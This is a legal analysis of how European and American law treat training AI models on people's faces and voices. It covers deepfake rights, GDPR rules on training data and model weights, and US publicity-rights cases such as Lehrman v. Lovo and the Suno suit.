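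#### "Made available to the public"

Both sections apply only when somebody makes the imitation available to the public. The ministry deliberately limited the protection to published imitations, explaining in its notes that the main purpose is to give people a clear legal ground for demanding removal from online platforms. The sections don't cover collecting the actor's photographs, training a base model on them, training an adapter or generating a replica for oneself.

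The draft's wording makes it difficult to argue that uploading an adapter of the actor makes an imitation available, because nobody could confuse an adapter file with the actor. Someone could reply that anyone who downloads the adapter can produce an imitation within minutes, but a court that accepted this would have to treat the means of imitation as an imitation, which the draft does not do. The sample pictures that uploaders often show beside an adapter are easier to cover, since they are themselves published imitations.

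A performer's existing right over recordings may apply earlier than the new one, because it covers copying, and a developer has to copy the performer's two hours of recordings to train a voice model on them. That claim is subject to copyright law's exceptions for text and data mining. The right also protects the recordings, not the voice itself, so the performer could not use it if the developer trained the model on recordings of a human impersonator.

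#### Satire and death

Section 73a does not apply to imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society. But satire loses this protection if it amounts to misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The ministry counts life, health, privacy, reputation and property among these.

The exception for satire matters less than it seems to. Obvious satire confuses nobody, so it falls outside the right anyway. Only satire realistic enough to fool people needs the exception, and it is the kind most likely to count as misinformation. Political satire also often aims to damage reputations. Kulturudvalget's *Spørgsmål 29*, a written question to the minister from parliament's culture committee, raised the think tank Justitia's concern that Danish law has no clear definition of "misinformation".

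Stampe has conceded that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. Someone once used a photograph from her profile to make a video in which she appeared to speak. She told reporters that it felt like a serious intrusion, even if the word "satire" appeared at the end. Under the draft, she might well lose a case over that video, depending on how clear the satire was to viewers.

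Both rights last until 50 years after the end of the year in which the person died. The ministry argues that imitations of the dead can hurt surviving relatives and spread political misinformation. These reasons would justify some protection after death, but they don't explain why it should last five times as long as relatives' control over portraits under the German statute.

### The Dutch proposal

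The Dutch government has put a similar right out for consultation. Hugenholtz compares the two proposals and finds the Dutch one more commercial. Its protection would last 70 years after death. People could license their deepfake right under rules borrowed from authors' contracts, and could assign it for film productions. In its explanatory memorandum, the government begins with fraud and sexual deepfakes but also welcomes new business opportunities, citing the digital versions of ABBA and Kiss.

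The Dutch right may also begin earlier than the Danish one. Hugenholtz describes both bills as giving people control over "the making and making available" of deepfakes. That is wrong for the Danish draft, which does not cover private making. If it is right for the Dutch text, the Dutch right would apply as soon as a user generates a replica, even if no one else has seen it. Neither proposal would require consent for training.

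### Whether identity should become intellectual property

Hugenholtz mainly objects that both governments have picked the wrong kind of right because, as Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro also argue, a face is not a creation. The European Commission made much the same point in its comments to Denmark in February 2026. In *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes* (2026), Communia welcomed those comments as support for its view that copyright is the wrong framework.

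Taken alone, this argument is about classification, which does not matter to a person who gets a fake video removed. The Danish ministry can answer that it is placing a new right in a convenient statute, not creating copyright in faces, and it states in its notes that section 73a supplements the unwritten personality rights without replacing them. Karttunen accepts that description in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a European Parliament briefing.

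Hugenholtz's stronger argument is that legislators design property rights so that owners can trade them, and a tradeable right to deepfakes encourages people to make more deepfakes. Film studios, record companies and the estates of dead stars would gain most. Charlie Chaplin and Elvis Presley both died in 1977, so a 70-year term would let their estates earn money from replicas until the end of 2047. Ordinary people risk signing the right away. Hugenholtz imagines technology companies buying up such rights cheaply and later selling replicas of the dead to their families. The law professor Bart Custers, whom Leiden University quotes alongside Visser, also calls it dangerous to commercialise human identity.

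This criticism applies more to the Dutch proposal than to the Danish one. Hugenholtz himself writes that Denmark would let performers assign and license their right but would make the general right subject to strict consent. The difference is less clear in the ministry's notes, which allow people to transfer by agreement both their consent and the right to use an imitation afterwards.

Critics also doubt that Europe needs another right. Portante and D'Alessandro (2026), in *Modern problems do not require modern solutions*, list data protection, criminal law and personality rights among the existing ways to deal with deepfakes. The Danish ministry's own notes partly support this view, citing a 1965 Supreme Court judgment that already forbade the commercial use of a person's image without consent and a 2010 judgment on compensation for unlawful publication. Section 73a would add a simple rule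 that covers non-commercial sharing and requires no proof of intent, a real but modest improvement for someone trying to persuade a platform to act.

The best argument for a new right is that existing rights, which are mainly defensive, leave gaps. According to Verfassungsblog, they offer no developed system for licensing a likeness, and courts lack established standards for valuing a misused face or voice. A contract between a voice performer and a studio binds only those two. If a stranger clones the voice, the studio may be unable to sue. That risk makes its licence worth less and probably lowers the performer's fee.

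The Berlin decision suggests that the damages gap is smaller than this, at least for professionals. The court had no special statute, but it based damages on what a licence would have cost. Private people are worse off, because a licence to use an unknown face might cost close to nothing. The Danish draft would not change that, since it leaves claims under section 73a to the general law of damages. Legislators could help ordinary victims by setting a minimum sum for each violation, without making the rights to a person's face transferable.

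There is a licensing gap, but filling it brings back the conflict between selling a likeness and keeping control of it. A proposal on Verfassungsblog would allow commercial licences only with moral rights at least as strong as those of authors, so that people keep some control after signing. Data protection law gives them more control by letting them withdraw consent at any time, but a studio that has paid to train a voice model will want permission that lasts as long as the model.

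## Data protection law as Europe's rule on training

European image rights mostly apply only once somebody shows a picture to others. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, applies as soon as an organisation collects a photograph or recording of an identifiable person, and continues to apply while the organisation stores the file and trains a model on it. This makes it the main European law on training with people's likenesses. It allows such training only under certain conditions.

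The regulation covers developers established in the EU, and developers elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A foreign developer that copies European photographs but has no European customers may not be covered. The regulation also exempts what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes, which can include fine-tuning a model at home.

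### Personal data and biometric data

Personal data means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A photograph of a clearly visible face qualifies even if it has no name attached and the developer doesn't care whose face it is, because other people can work that out. The private person's 20 photographs and the voice performer's recordings are therefore personal data.

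Under the GDPR, a photograph becomes biometric data only when somebody processes it by technical means that allow unique identification, as face-recognition software does when it turns a face into measurements and compares them with others. Article 9 prohibits using biometric data to identify people, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Training an image generator on captioned photographs normally doesn't involve such processing. Voice cloning comes closer, because its numerical summary of a speaker could also be used to recognise them, but a system that uses the summary only for imitation probably falls outside the prohibition. A developer who ran face recognition over a whole dataset to find one person's pictures would probably fall within it, even if the aim was to delete those pictures.

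Article 9 also protects information about health, religion, sexual orientation and several other matters, which causes developers more trouble. One of the 20 photographs might show the private person in a hospital bed. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without being able to separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. Taken literally, this would outlaw almost any large collection of photographs from the web. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued its main guidance on AI models in December 2024. That guidance, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), repeats the court's rule but does not analyse what it means for training.

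### The legitimate-interests test

A developer needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. Nobody could realistically get consent from everyone in a dataset of billions of pictures, so developers usually rely on the ground called legitimate interests. To use it, a developer has to pass all three steps of a test.

The developer must first have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. A commercial interest can qualify, and the EDPB gives the example of building a chatbot. Building an image generator would presumably qualify too, but collecting pictures in case they prove useful would not.

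Next, the use must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work just as well. The developer could do without these particular 20 photographs, but the same is true of almost anyone's, and it does need a great many pictures of people. It should, however, have a reason for keeping names attached to them, because a model can learn what faces look like without learning which name goes with which face. The developer could replace private people's names in the captions with invented ones, a kind of substitution that the EDPB lists among its possible safeguards.

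The last step is to weigh the developer's interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. The balance depends on how sensitive the data is, how many people it concerns, what could happen to them and whether they could reasonably have expected this use. The private person posted the pictures for friends and has no relationship with the developer. The EDPB warns that scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, can affect people significantly because it is so indiscriminate. It adds that mentioning AI training in a privacy policy does not necessarily make people expect it. It helps the developer that the pictures were already public and that the finished model very probably cannot draw the private person.

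Safeguards can shift the balance of interests in favour of allowing training. The EDPB suggests waiting between collection and training so that people have time to object, letting them opt out without giving a reason, and skipping websites whose owners signal that they object to scraping. Controls that stop users from making deepfakes can also help make the training itself lawful, even though they apply at the output stage, because they reduce the likelihood of harm.

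The developer has a reasonable case for using the private person's photographs if it removed the names and offers an opt-out that works. Its case is much weaker if it copied the photographs with their captions and told nobody. The actor released publicity photographs so that they would circulate, which weakens any claim to be surprised, but the possible consequences are more serious because the model can draw the actor from a name alone.

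### The Cologne decision on Meta

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne applied this test to Meta's announced plan to train its AI on what adults in the EU had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram, including pictures, videos and sound recordings. The training was due to start on 27 May. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, asked for an urgent injunction, and the court refused.

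The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant adapted to regional habits. The consumer organisation argued that artificial or anonymised data would be enough, and that Meta had to show a need for every item. The judges saw no reliable alternative and declined to set requirements that nobody could meet. In the balancing step, it mattered to them that anyone could already see the posts, often through a search engine. Meta had also removed some identifying details, and users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private.

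The court thought that users could have expected this use only for material posted from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta first announced and later postponed. It still allowed training on older posts, because users could object. The court's reasoning depends heavily on Meta's safeguards, though it did not impose them as conditions.

One gap matters especially for likeness. If a friend posted a picture of the private person, only the friend could keep it out of the training data. Nobody could object for the accounts of schools and clubs. The judges acknowledged this but considered the intrusion fairly slight. They also declined to consider what people might later do with the model, such as spreading disinformation, because victims could take separate action. The judgment therefore barely addresses the danger of deepfakes.

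The court's treatment of sensitive data is also open to doubt. The ban on processing such data has an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves, but the exception cannot cover what others posted about them. The judges borrowed a rule for search engines and held that, for material posted by others, the ban takes effect only when the person asks for its removal. Moos (2025), a German lawyer, said this argument was on "thin ice". The judges noted that the question might have to go to the Court of Justice in full proceedings.

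The ruling is final for the urgent application, but the parties can still bring a full case, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected another application against Meta. According to PPC Land, the court found that the claimant had waited too long, and it confirmed that the training would include children's data posted by adults.

The Cologne ruling offers little support to developers who scrape the web. Meta could email its users and offer them an objection form, whereas a dataset compiler such as LAION has no such contact with the people in its data. The judges wrote that scraping would intrude considerably more on people's rights because Meta's safeguards would not work there. They also refused to accept that people should expect scraping just because the industry does it routinely.

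### Whether the weights still contain the person

A developer can delete the photographs once training is over. If the weights then contain no personal data, the GDPR no longer governs storing or sharing the model, though it still covers personal data that users enter or the model generates. If the weights do contain personal data, everyone who stores or runs the model may have duties towards the people whose data it contains.

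According to the EDPB, whether a model is anonymous depends on the model. It considers that information about people can remain "absorbed" in the weights, even though the weights look nothing like the original records. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from the weights must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through prompts. This applies to every person in the training data and takes into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Published weights are harder to defend than a model that only a company's employees can use, because unknown people may attack them in unknown ways. Output filters help with prompts but do nothing to prevent direct extraction.

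Some models cannot count as anonymous, such as the EDPB's example of a generative model fine-tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice. A clone of the voice performer fits that example exactly, and an adapter trained on the private person's 20 photographs should be treated the same way. Its maker might rely on the household exemption while keeping it at home, but not after offering it to the public on a hosting site.

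A base model that can draw the actor probably fails as well, because typing a name is an ordinary way to get the picture. The result is normally a new image and may be wrong in its details, but the EDPB counts inaccurate information that a model has inferred statistically as personal data. This does little for the private person, because a model can fail the test because of the actor even if its weights contain nothing about the private person. At most, a specialist might be able to infer that the 20 photographs were in the training set.

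#### The Hamburg view

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had taken the opposite position on language models five months earlier. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that such models store no personal data. Before training, software cuts text into fragments called tokens, so that the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then records how strongly fragments are associated in different contexts. In the authority's view, these associations describe patterns in language and do not relate to Ms Müller. The authority adds that extracting training data usually requires expert attacks, which no one is reasonably likely to use because they may take disproportionate effort or even be illegal.

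People can therefore demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. And if a developer trained a model unlawfully, another company may still use it lawfully.

HmbBfDI wrote only about language models, and its reasoning transfers poorly to image generators. The pixels of a digital photograph also mean nothing on their own, yet the photograph is personal data. Although a computer can restore a photograph exactly and no key restores the training data from a model, information does not have to be an exact copy to relate to somebody. The argument about expert attacks fails for the actor, whose face appears when a user types a name.

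The Hamburg authority's claims about language models have also lost support. It wrote that nobody can adjust particular weights without risking the whole model, but *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) points to research that altered specific facts in models. Germany's federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), stated that models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. According to Moos, the Schleswig-Holstein court reasoned that if personal data appears in the output, it must also be in the model. The Hamburg authority may even have abandoned its position. Pesch (2025), a legal scholar who disagrees with that position, reports that according to two independent sources, the authority did so expressly at the Cologne hearing.

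The EDPB's approach is more convincing, at least for people a model can depict on request. It guides the authorities but does not bind courts.

#### Two copyright rulings

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases, and in November 2025 two of them gave different answers on whether a model contains the works it learned from.

The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November for GEMA, a German organisation that manages music rights, after OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts. CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI* explains that the court found the model contained a reproduction because it could produce recognisable lyrics, even though they existed only as probability values spread across many weights. Copyright law's exception for text and data mining did not help OpenAI because, according to Meese (2025) in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against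 OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court applied it to copying during the preparation of training data but not to the training itself. OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

The photo agency Getty Images argued in the High Court in London that Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had brought into the United Kingdom, was an "infringing copy" of its pictures. The judge disagreed. In a passage that IRIS Merlin quotes, she found that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns. Getty had already abandoned its claims of direct copying, so she did not rule on the copying that training involves. In a further decision on 16 December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she gave Getty permission to appeal because the point was new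 and reasonable lawyers might differ on it. There appears to be no appeal ruling yet.

The Munich reasoning helps the actor more. If recognisable lyrics can be in a model without being stored as text, a recognisable face can be in one without being stored as a photograph. The analogy is limited, because the model reproduced the lyrics largely as written, while an image generator normally makes new pictures of the actor. The London ruling is a weaker guide to data protection, because the judge had to decide whether the weights were a copy of a work. The question under the GDPR is broader, namely whether they contain information about a person. Neither court ruled on likeness. The Munich judges dismissed a personality rights claim, but it concerned the songwriters' connection with their lyrics.

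### Objection and erasure

A person can object to any use of their data that rests on legitimate interests, but they must give grounds relating to their own situation. The private person might explain, for example, that a former partner is stalking them. The developer must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override the person's interests. Meta's opt-out required no grounds, so it went further than the GDPR's general rule.

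The right to erasure applies, among other cases, when a developer no longer needs the data, used it unlawfully or has no overriding reason to reject an objection. Deleting photographs from a dataset is simple once the developer has found them, but a developer with billions of files may be unable to tell which ones show the private person. It can then ask them for more information. The photographs' web addresses would be the most useful, because the developer would not have to run a face search through everybody else's pictures.

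These rights work best before training. Afterwards, the private person can have the photographs deleted so that the developer does not train the next model on them. Meta told the Cologne court that it would leave such data out of future training, so that the information would gradually fade. That is probably enough for someone the model cannot draw anyway.

The actor will want more, and on the EDPB's view the right to erasure should extend to the model's weights if they contain information about the actor's appearance. Removing one person from a trained model is technically difficult, though, and a developer may offer to block the actor's name in prompts instead. Under the Hamburg reasoning, the developer would only have to control inputs and outputs in this way. But the actor could argue, on the EDPB's reasoning, that the developer has not erased anything because a filter leaves the information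 in the weights.

Data protection authorities have stronger powers. According to the EDPB, they can fine a developer that trained unlawfully and order it to delete some or all of the dataset or, where proportionate, the model itself. An authority is unlikely to order a model deleted over 20 photographs, but unlawful use of millions of people's pictures would be a much stronger reason to do so. A developer can reduce its legal risk by making the model truly anonymous, because the EDPB considers that the unlawful training should then not affect the model's later use.

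### The ban on scraping faces

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited the sale or use of AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras. The best-known database of this kind belongs to Clearview AI, an American company that gathered billions of photographs so that police could identify strangers.

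The ban does not apply to a dataset for an image generator, which may contain the same indiscriminately gathered photographs, because its users do not match new faces against it to identify people. Someone can use an image generator to get a picture of an actor from the actor's name, but not to learn the name of a stranger they have photographed in the street. The ban is meant to prevent that kind of identification, which would leave nobody able to stay anonymous in public.

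Collecting 20 photographs of the private person to train an adapter also falls outside the ban, because the collection is targeted and produces no recognition database. The ban does not cover voice recordings either. But if somebody used an image generator's training data to build a face-recognition database, the ban could apply to that new use.

### The proposed amendment

EU legislators are negotiating a change to the GDPR that would expressly accept legitimate interests as a ground for AI training. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as intended to cut businesses' compliance costs. The member states agreed on their own version on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a new article would let companies rely on legitimate interests, without consent,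 to use personal data to develop and operate AI. Many developers already do so, but whether the law allows it has been disputed.

The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states. In early October its political camps were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The privacy organisation noyb is strongly opposed and, in *AI* (2026), calls the member states' text "digital expropriation".

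The amendment would make it very hard for the private person to argue that a developer needed consent. If the new article keeps the ordinary meaning of legitimate interests, the developer would still have to show that it needed the photographs and that its interest outweighed the person's. But authorities and courts might read the article as a sign that the balance normally favours developers. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the current definition of personal data, so the dispute about model weights would remain.

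## What American publicity law treats as use of a person

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so Americans who object to a model learning their face or voice mostly have to rely on state law. The obvious candidate is the right of publicity, but courts developed it for advertisements and merchandise, and plaintiffs have only recently asked judges to apply it to training. The details vary by state, but a plaintiff must generally show that the defendant took and used their identity without consent and gained a commercial advantage from the use.

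### Testing training against each element

American courts interpret *identity* broadly. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Bette Midler had turned down a car advertisement, so Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound like Midler's record. The agency had a licence for the song, and the advertisement did not use Midler's name or voice. A federal appeals court still held that deliberately imitating a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could violate her rights. The same court went further in *White v. Samsung* (1992). A Samsung advertisement showed a robot in a wig, dress and jewellery beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. The robot could not be mistaken for Vanna White, the show's hostess, but it plainly evoked her, and the court allowed her claim.

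These cases help the actor, because they show that a defendant can take someone's identity without copying a photograph or recording. But in both cases an audience recognised the person, and nobody recognises anyone by looking at a model's weights, so the actor would have to rely on the pictures the model produces. The private person, whom a base model very probably cannot draw, could point only to the 20 photographs in the dataset.

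*Use* is the hardest element to establish. Publicity cases have nearly always involved a defendant who showed or played a person's identity to somebody. A judge could reasonably decide that *use* requires this, even though a developer that trains on photographs uses them in the everyday sense.

To prove *commercial advantage*, a person must show a link between the developer's profit and their identity. The actor can argue that customers pay partly for the model's ability to draw famous people by name. The private person would struggle to make that argument, because removing the 20 photographs would make no noticeable difference to customers.

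*Lack of consent* is usually easy to show, since developers who scrape the web don't ask permission. It is harder to show if someone sold their recordings or uploaded them to a platform whose terms allow training.

### New York, California and Tennessee

New York's legislature created its right in 1903, after Abigail Roberson lost her case over the 25,000 copies of her portrait. Sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law forbid using a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. New York has no judge-made right beyond these sections, so a claim about training has to fit their wording.

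California allows two kinds of claim, one under a statute and one under common law, the rules that judges have developed. The statute, Civil Code section 3344, covers knowing use of a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising. Its minimum damages of $750 help people whose likeness has no market value, but a developer that scrapes billions of pictures can argue that it never knowingly used the private person's. The statute also covers only a person's actual voice, which is why Midler lost on that point but won under common law. The common-law claim covers appropriating someone's identity for the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise", so it is more promising for the actor.

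Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, including simulations of it. It covers making an unauthorised voice or likeness available to the public, whether or not the defendant is advertising anything. The Act is much broader than New York's rule, but it still requires that something reach the public.

Neither New York's section 50 nor the ELVIS Act mentions training. A legislature could settle the question by specifying whether its statute covers training. States keep amending these statutes, as Arkansas did in 2025 to address AI, so a developer should check the current wording in each state where it does business.

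### Lehrman v. Lovo

A federal court in New York addressed many of these questions on 10 July 2025, in a case brought by two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage. The judge had to assume that their allegations were true when deciding which claims could continue (Oetken, 2025, *Opinion and Order*).

Lovo, a text-to-speech software company, had hired both actors anonymously through the freelance site Fiverr. It paid Lehrman $1,200 and assured him that the recordings were for internal, academic research. It paid Sage $400 for what it called test scripts for radio advertisements. In 2023 they heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded just like Lehrman, and discovered that Lovo was selling clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

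The actors claimed that Lovo had infringed their copyright by training on the recordings. Oetken dismissed this claim because they had alleged only that Lovo used their voices "to train" its software, without explaining what training is or which of a copyright owner's rights it infringed. He let them amend the claim and thought the problem might be easy to fix. They could not fix their copyright claim over the clones, because the Copyright Act allows anyone to make a new recording that merely imitates the sounds of an old one. Sage could still sue over a presentation to investors that included part of her original recording.

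The New York publicity claims survived. Lovo pointed out that a 2021 amendment protects digital replicas of dead people but does not mention the living. Oetken answered that New York's highest court had already accepted that a computer-generated image can be a portrait, so living people didn't need the amendment, and he saw no reason to treat voices differently. He also ruled that Lovo could not escape liability by giving the voices invented names. The actors had shown enough use in advertising and trade, because Lovo had played the clones in its investor presentation, online tutorials and promotional articles.

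All of those uses came after training. In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, law professor Tushnet calls the ruling "a little wobbly" on whether selling the clone is itself a use for trade, and reads earlier New York cases as holding that it cannot be. If that reading is right, a company could sell a clone of the performer's voice in New York with little risk under the publicity statute, as long as it advertised with someone else's voice.

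The actors' contract claim also survived, and it may be more useful to performers at the training stage. A promise to use recordings only for research can rule out training a commercial model even if publicity law does not. A contract claim doesn't help people whose recordings the developer took from the web.

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to *lerhman v lovo*, a page on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. They defended their rewritten training claim in a brief, *Lehrman et al v. Lovo Inc* (2025). In its *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Lovo called the claim "conclusory, speculative" and inconsistent with public information. Lovo then filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which normally means selling off a company's assets. Oetken paused the case on 28 May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on the motion, according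 to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, so the actors may recover little even if the case resumes and they win.

### Suing over the weights

Musicians suing Suno, an AI music company, challenge training more directly. Jason Isbell, David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle filed their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in Massachusetts on 31 August. They argue that Suno used their identities commercially by encoding them in its model's weights without consent.

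They object that a user who types only a musician's name into Suno gets a song, a description and a picture that evoke the musician. They do not accuse Suno of reproducing any particular recording or claim rights over a genre. A streaming service uses the name to find the musician's own work, but they argue that in Suno's product the name "points inward to a capability built into Suno's model".

This is a clever answer to the problem that no audience sees the weights. The musicians treat the ability to imitate as what Suno sells, and the prompt only as evidence of what Suno had already built. They rely on *White* to argue that an imitation need not be exact. They also say that fame doesn't matter, because anyone whose name works as a prompt has an identity that Suno found useful. The actor would meet that test, but the private person would not.

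The musicians' examples vary in strength. Given the prompt "buddy guy", Suno allegedly returned a blues song with vocals like those of the guitarist and singer Buddy Guy. For Calle, a saxophonist from Florida, it returned Latin jazz and a picture of a saxophone in the shadow of palm trees, which could fit many saxophonists.

Suno's defence fits Calle's example better than Guy's. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) summarises the company's arguments: its software replaces artists' names with descriptions of genres, its training data has no field for those names, the user writes the prompt, and the law doesn't protect style. The missing field may matter less than Suno suggests, since a model could learn to connect names with recordings from other text that accompanied them.

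No court has decided who is right. The musicians amended their complaint on 24 November, adding sixteen more acts. The next day, the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss because of the amendment, without ruling on the merits. In September, FindLaw noted that no court had decided whether these state-law protections apply to AI training.

The amended complaint also covers a newer model that Suno says it trained only on licensed music. The musicians say this model still imitates named artists. If so, licensing the recordings does not solve the likeness problem, because a record company can own a recording without having the singer's permission to imitate their voice.

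### The copyright obstacle

Federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state claims that are essentially copyright claims. This is a serious obstacle to publicity claims about training, because a developer has to copy recordings to train on them.

David Greene, a former NPR radio host, filed *Greene v. Google* (2026) in a California state court in January. He alleges that the male voice in Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcasts, imitates his own. Google had the case moved to federal court, arguing that Greene was really complaining about copies of his broadcasts. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed and sent the case back in his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). He reasoned that copyright can cover a recording but not a voice, and that Greene's claims were about what the software produced. He thought the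 case was just like *Midler*, "but with AI rather than a voice actor".

The state court has since let Greene's case proceed (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). Greene might win without proving anything about training, because he alleges that Google made the voice resemble his "regardless of the precise technical means used".

The reasoning that allowed Greene's claims to survive makes a claim about training harder to sustain. Breyer wrote in a footnote that copyright law would preempt Greene's unfair-competition claim to the extent that the alleged wrong was the copying itself. A plaintiff who challenges copying during training therefore risks losing the claim to preemption. Challenging the output instead can avoid preemption but does not address the training.

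The Suno musicians try to avoid preemption by basing their claim on the encoded identity, which is neither a recording nor a finished song. They argue that a performer's identity belongs to the performer, whoever owns the copyright. Oetken reasoned similarly in the Lovo case, finding no preemption because New York's statute protects a person's identity. The musicians' argument is plausible, but it will work only if a court accepts that encoding someone's identity is different from copying their recordings.

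### Liability for making a tool

Legislators can also restrict the tools for making a replica before anyone makes one. The ELVIS Act makes people liable for distributing an algorithm, software or other tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without permission.

The NO FAKES Act (S.4591), a U.S. Senate bill, would introduce a similar rule nationally. It would give individuals an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). It would prohibit distributing unauthorised deepfakes and offering a product or service "primarily designed to create them". The version introduced in 2025 applied the second prohibition to products designed to replicate specifically identified people, products with little other commercial use, and products marketed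 for that purpose.

Suppose a hobbyist trains an adapter on the private person's 20 photographs and uploads it to a hosting site. The file's main function is to produce that person's likeness, so it fits Tennessee's wording well and probably the federal bill's too. The hobbyist could argue that the adapter also draws landscapes, but the base model could already do that. Both rules require somebody to distribute or offer the tool, so they wouldn't apply to a hobbyist who trained the adapter and kept it at home.

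A base model that can draw the actor by name would probably fall outside both rules, because that is only one of the many things it can do. American copyright law treats general-purpose equipment similarly. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders that customers could use to infringe copyright, because the recorders also had substantial lawful uses. A developer could weaken this defence by advertising its model as a way to get pictures of the actor.

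The rules are harder to apply to a service that clones any voice from a short sample. Such a service exists to reproduce particular people's voices, but many customers may be cloning their own or have permission to clone someone else's. A court would probably have to look at how the company designed and promoted the service.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act by voice vote on 18 June 2026. The bill then had seven Democratic and eight Republican co-sponsors, and Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House to include it in a larger package on AI and child safety. The full Senate and the House must still pass it. If they don't do so before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

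### Free speech

The NO FAKES Act would penalise individuals who distribute unauthorised deepfakes and platforms that make no good-faith effort to remove them. A platform could owe up to $750,000 per embodiment of an unauthorised work. The bill exempts uses such as parody, news and documentaries, and lets people challenge mistaken removals. The committee also limited liability for deepfakes that coincidentally resemble someone who isn't famous.

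Four senators still raised concerns, mostly about speech. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objects that the bill would encourage platforms to remove lawful material. This seems right about the incentives, since a platform that risks a large penalty for leaving a video up has good reason to remove doubtful ones. The bill's main sponsor, Senator Chris Coons, calls it a "real compromise", and YouTube, which would have to apply it, supports it. The exemptions would protect anyone who reaches a court well, but they would do less for a satirist if a platform removes their video during an election campaign and restores it after the vote.

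Extending publicity rights to training could also let politicians obstruct satire that the law protects, by keeping themselves out of training data. Someone who wants to make a satirical picture of a politician with an image generator needs a model that has learned what the politician looks like, or a photograph to give it.

Supporters of a training right can reply that a company selling a model isn't satirising anyone. The Suno musicians similarly argue that, whatever a user's creative purpose, Suno's own conduct came earlier and was commercial. That is a fair point about the company, but a training right would still deprive satirists of the tool.

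The law's existing protections for speech are also hard to apply to a model. New York's statute does not cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest. California's Supreme Court has asked since 2001 whether an artist added enough expression to transform the likeness. A judge can apply that test to a drawing on a T-shirt. It would be much easier to apply to the pictures a model produces than to the model itself, because the same weights can produce a plain portrait of a politician or a savage caricature.

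### Illinois and the collection of voiceprints

Illinois restricts collection directly, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that training is a commercial use of their identity. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company must publish a retention policy, give written notice and get a written release before it collects someone's voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. The law protects people whether or not their voice has market value. It allows $1,000 in damages for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. It has led to thousands of lawsuits, and most of the settlements have involved time clocks that scan employees' fingerprints, according to Capitol News Illinois.

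In May 2026, a group of Chicago journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine class actions over voice models. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* lists the defendants as Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) notes that independent musicians had already filed similar suits against Google, Suno and Uncharted Labs.

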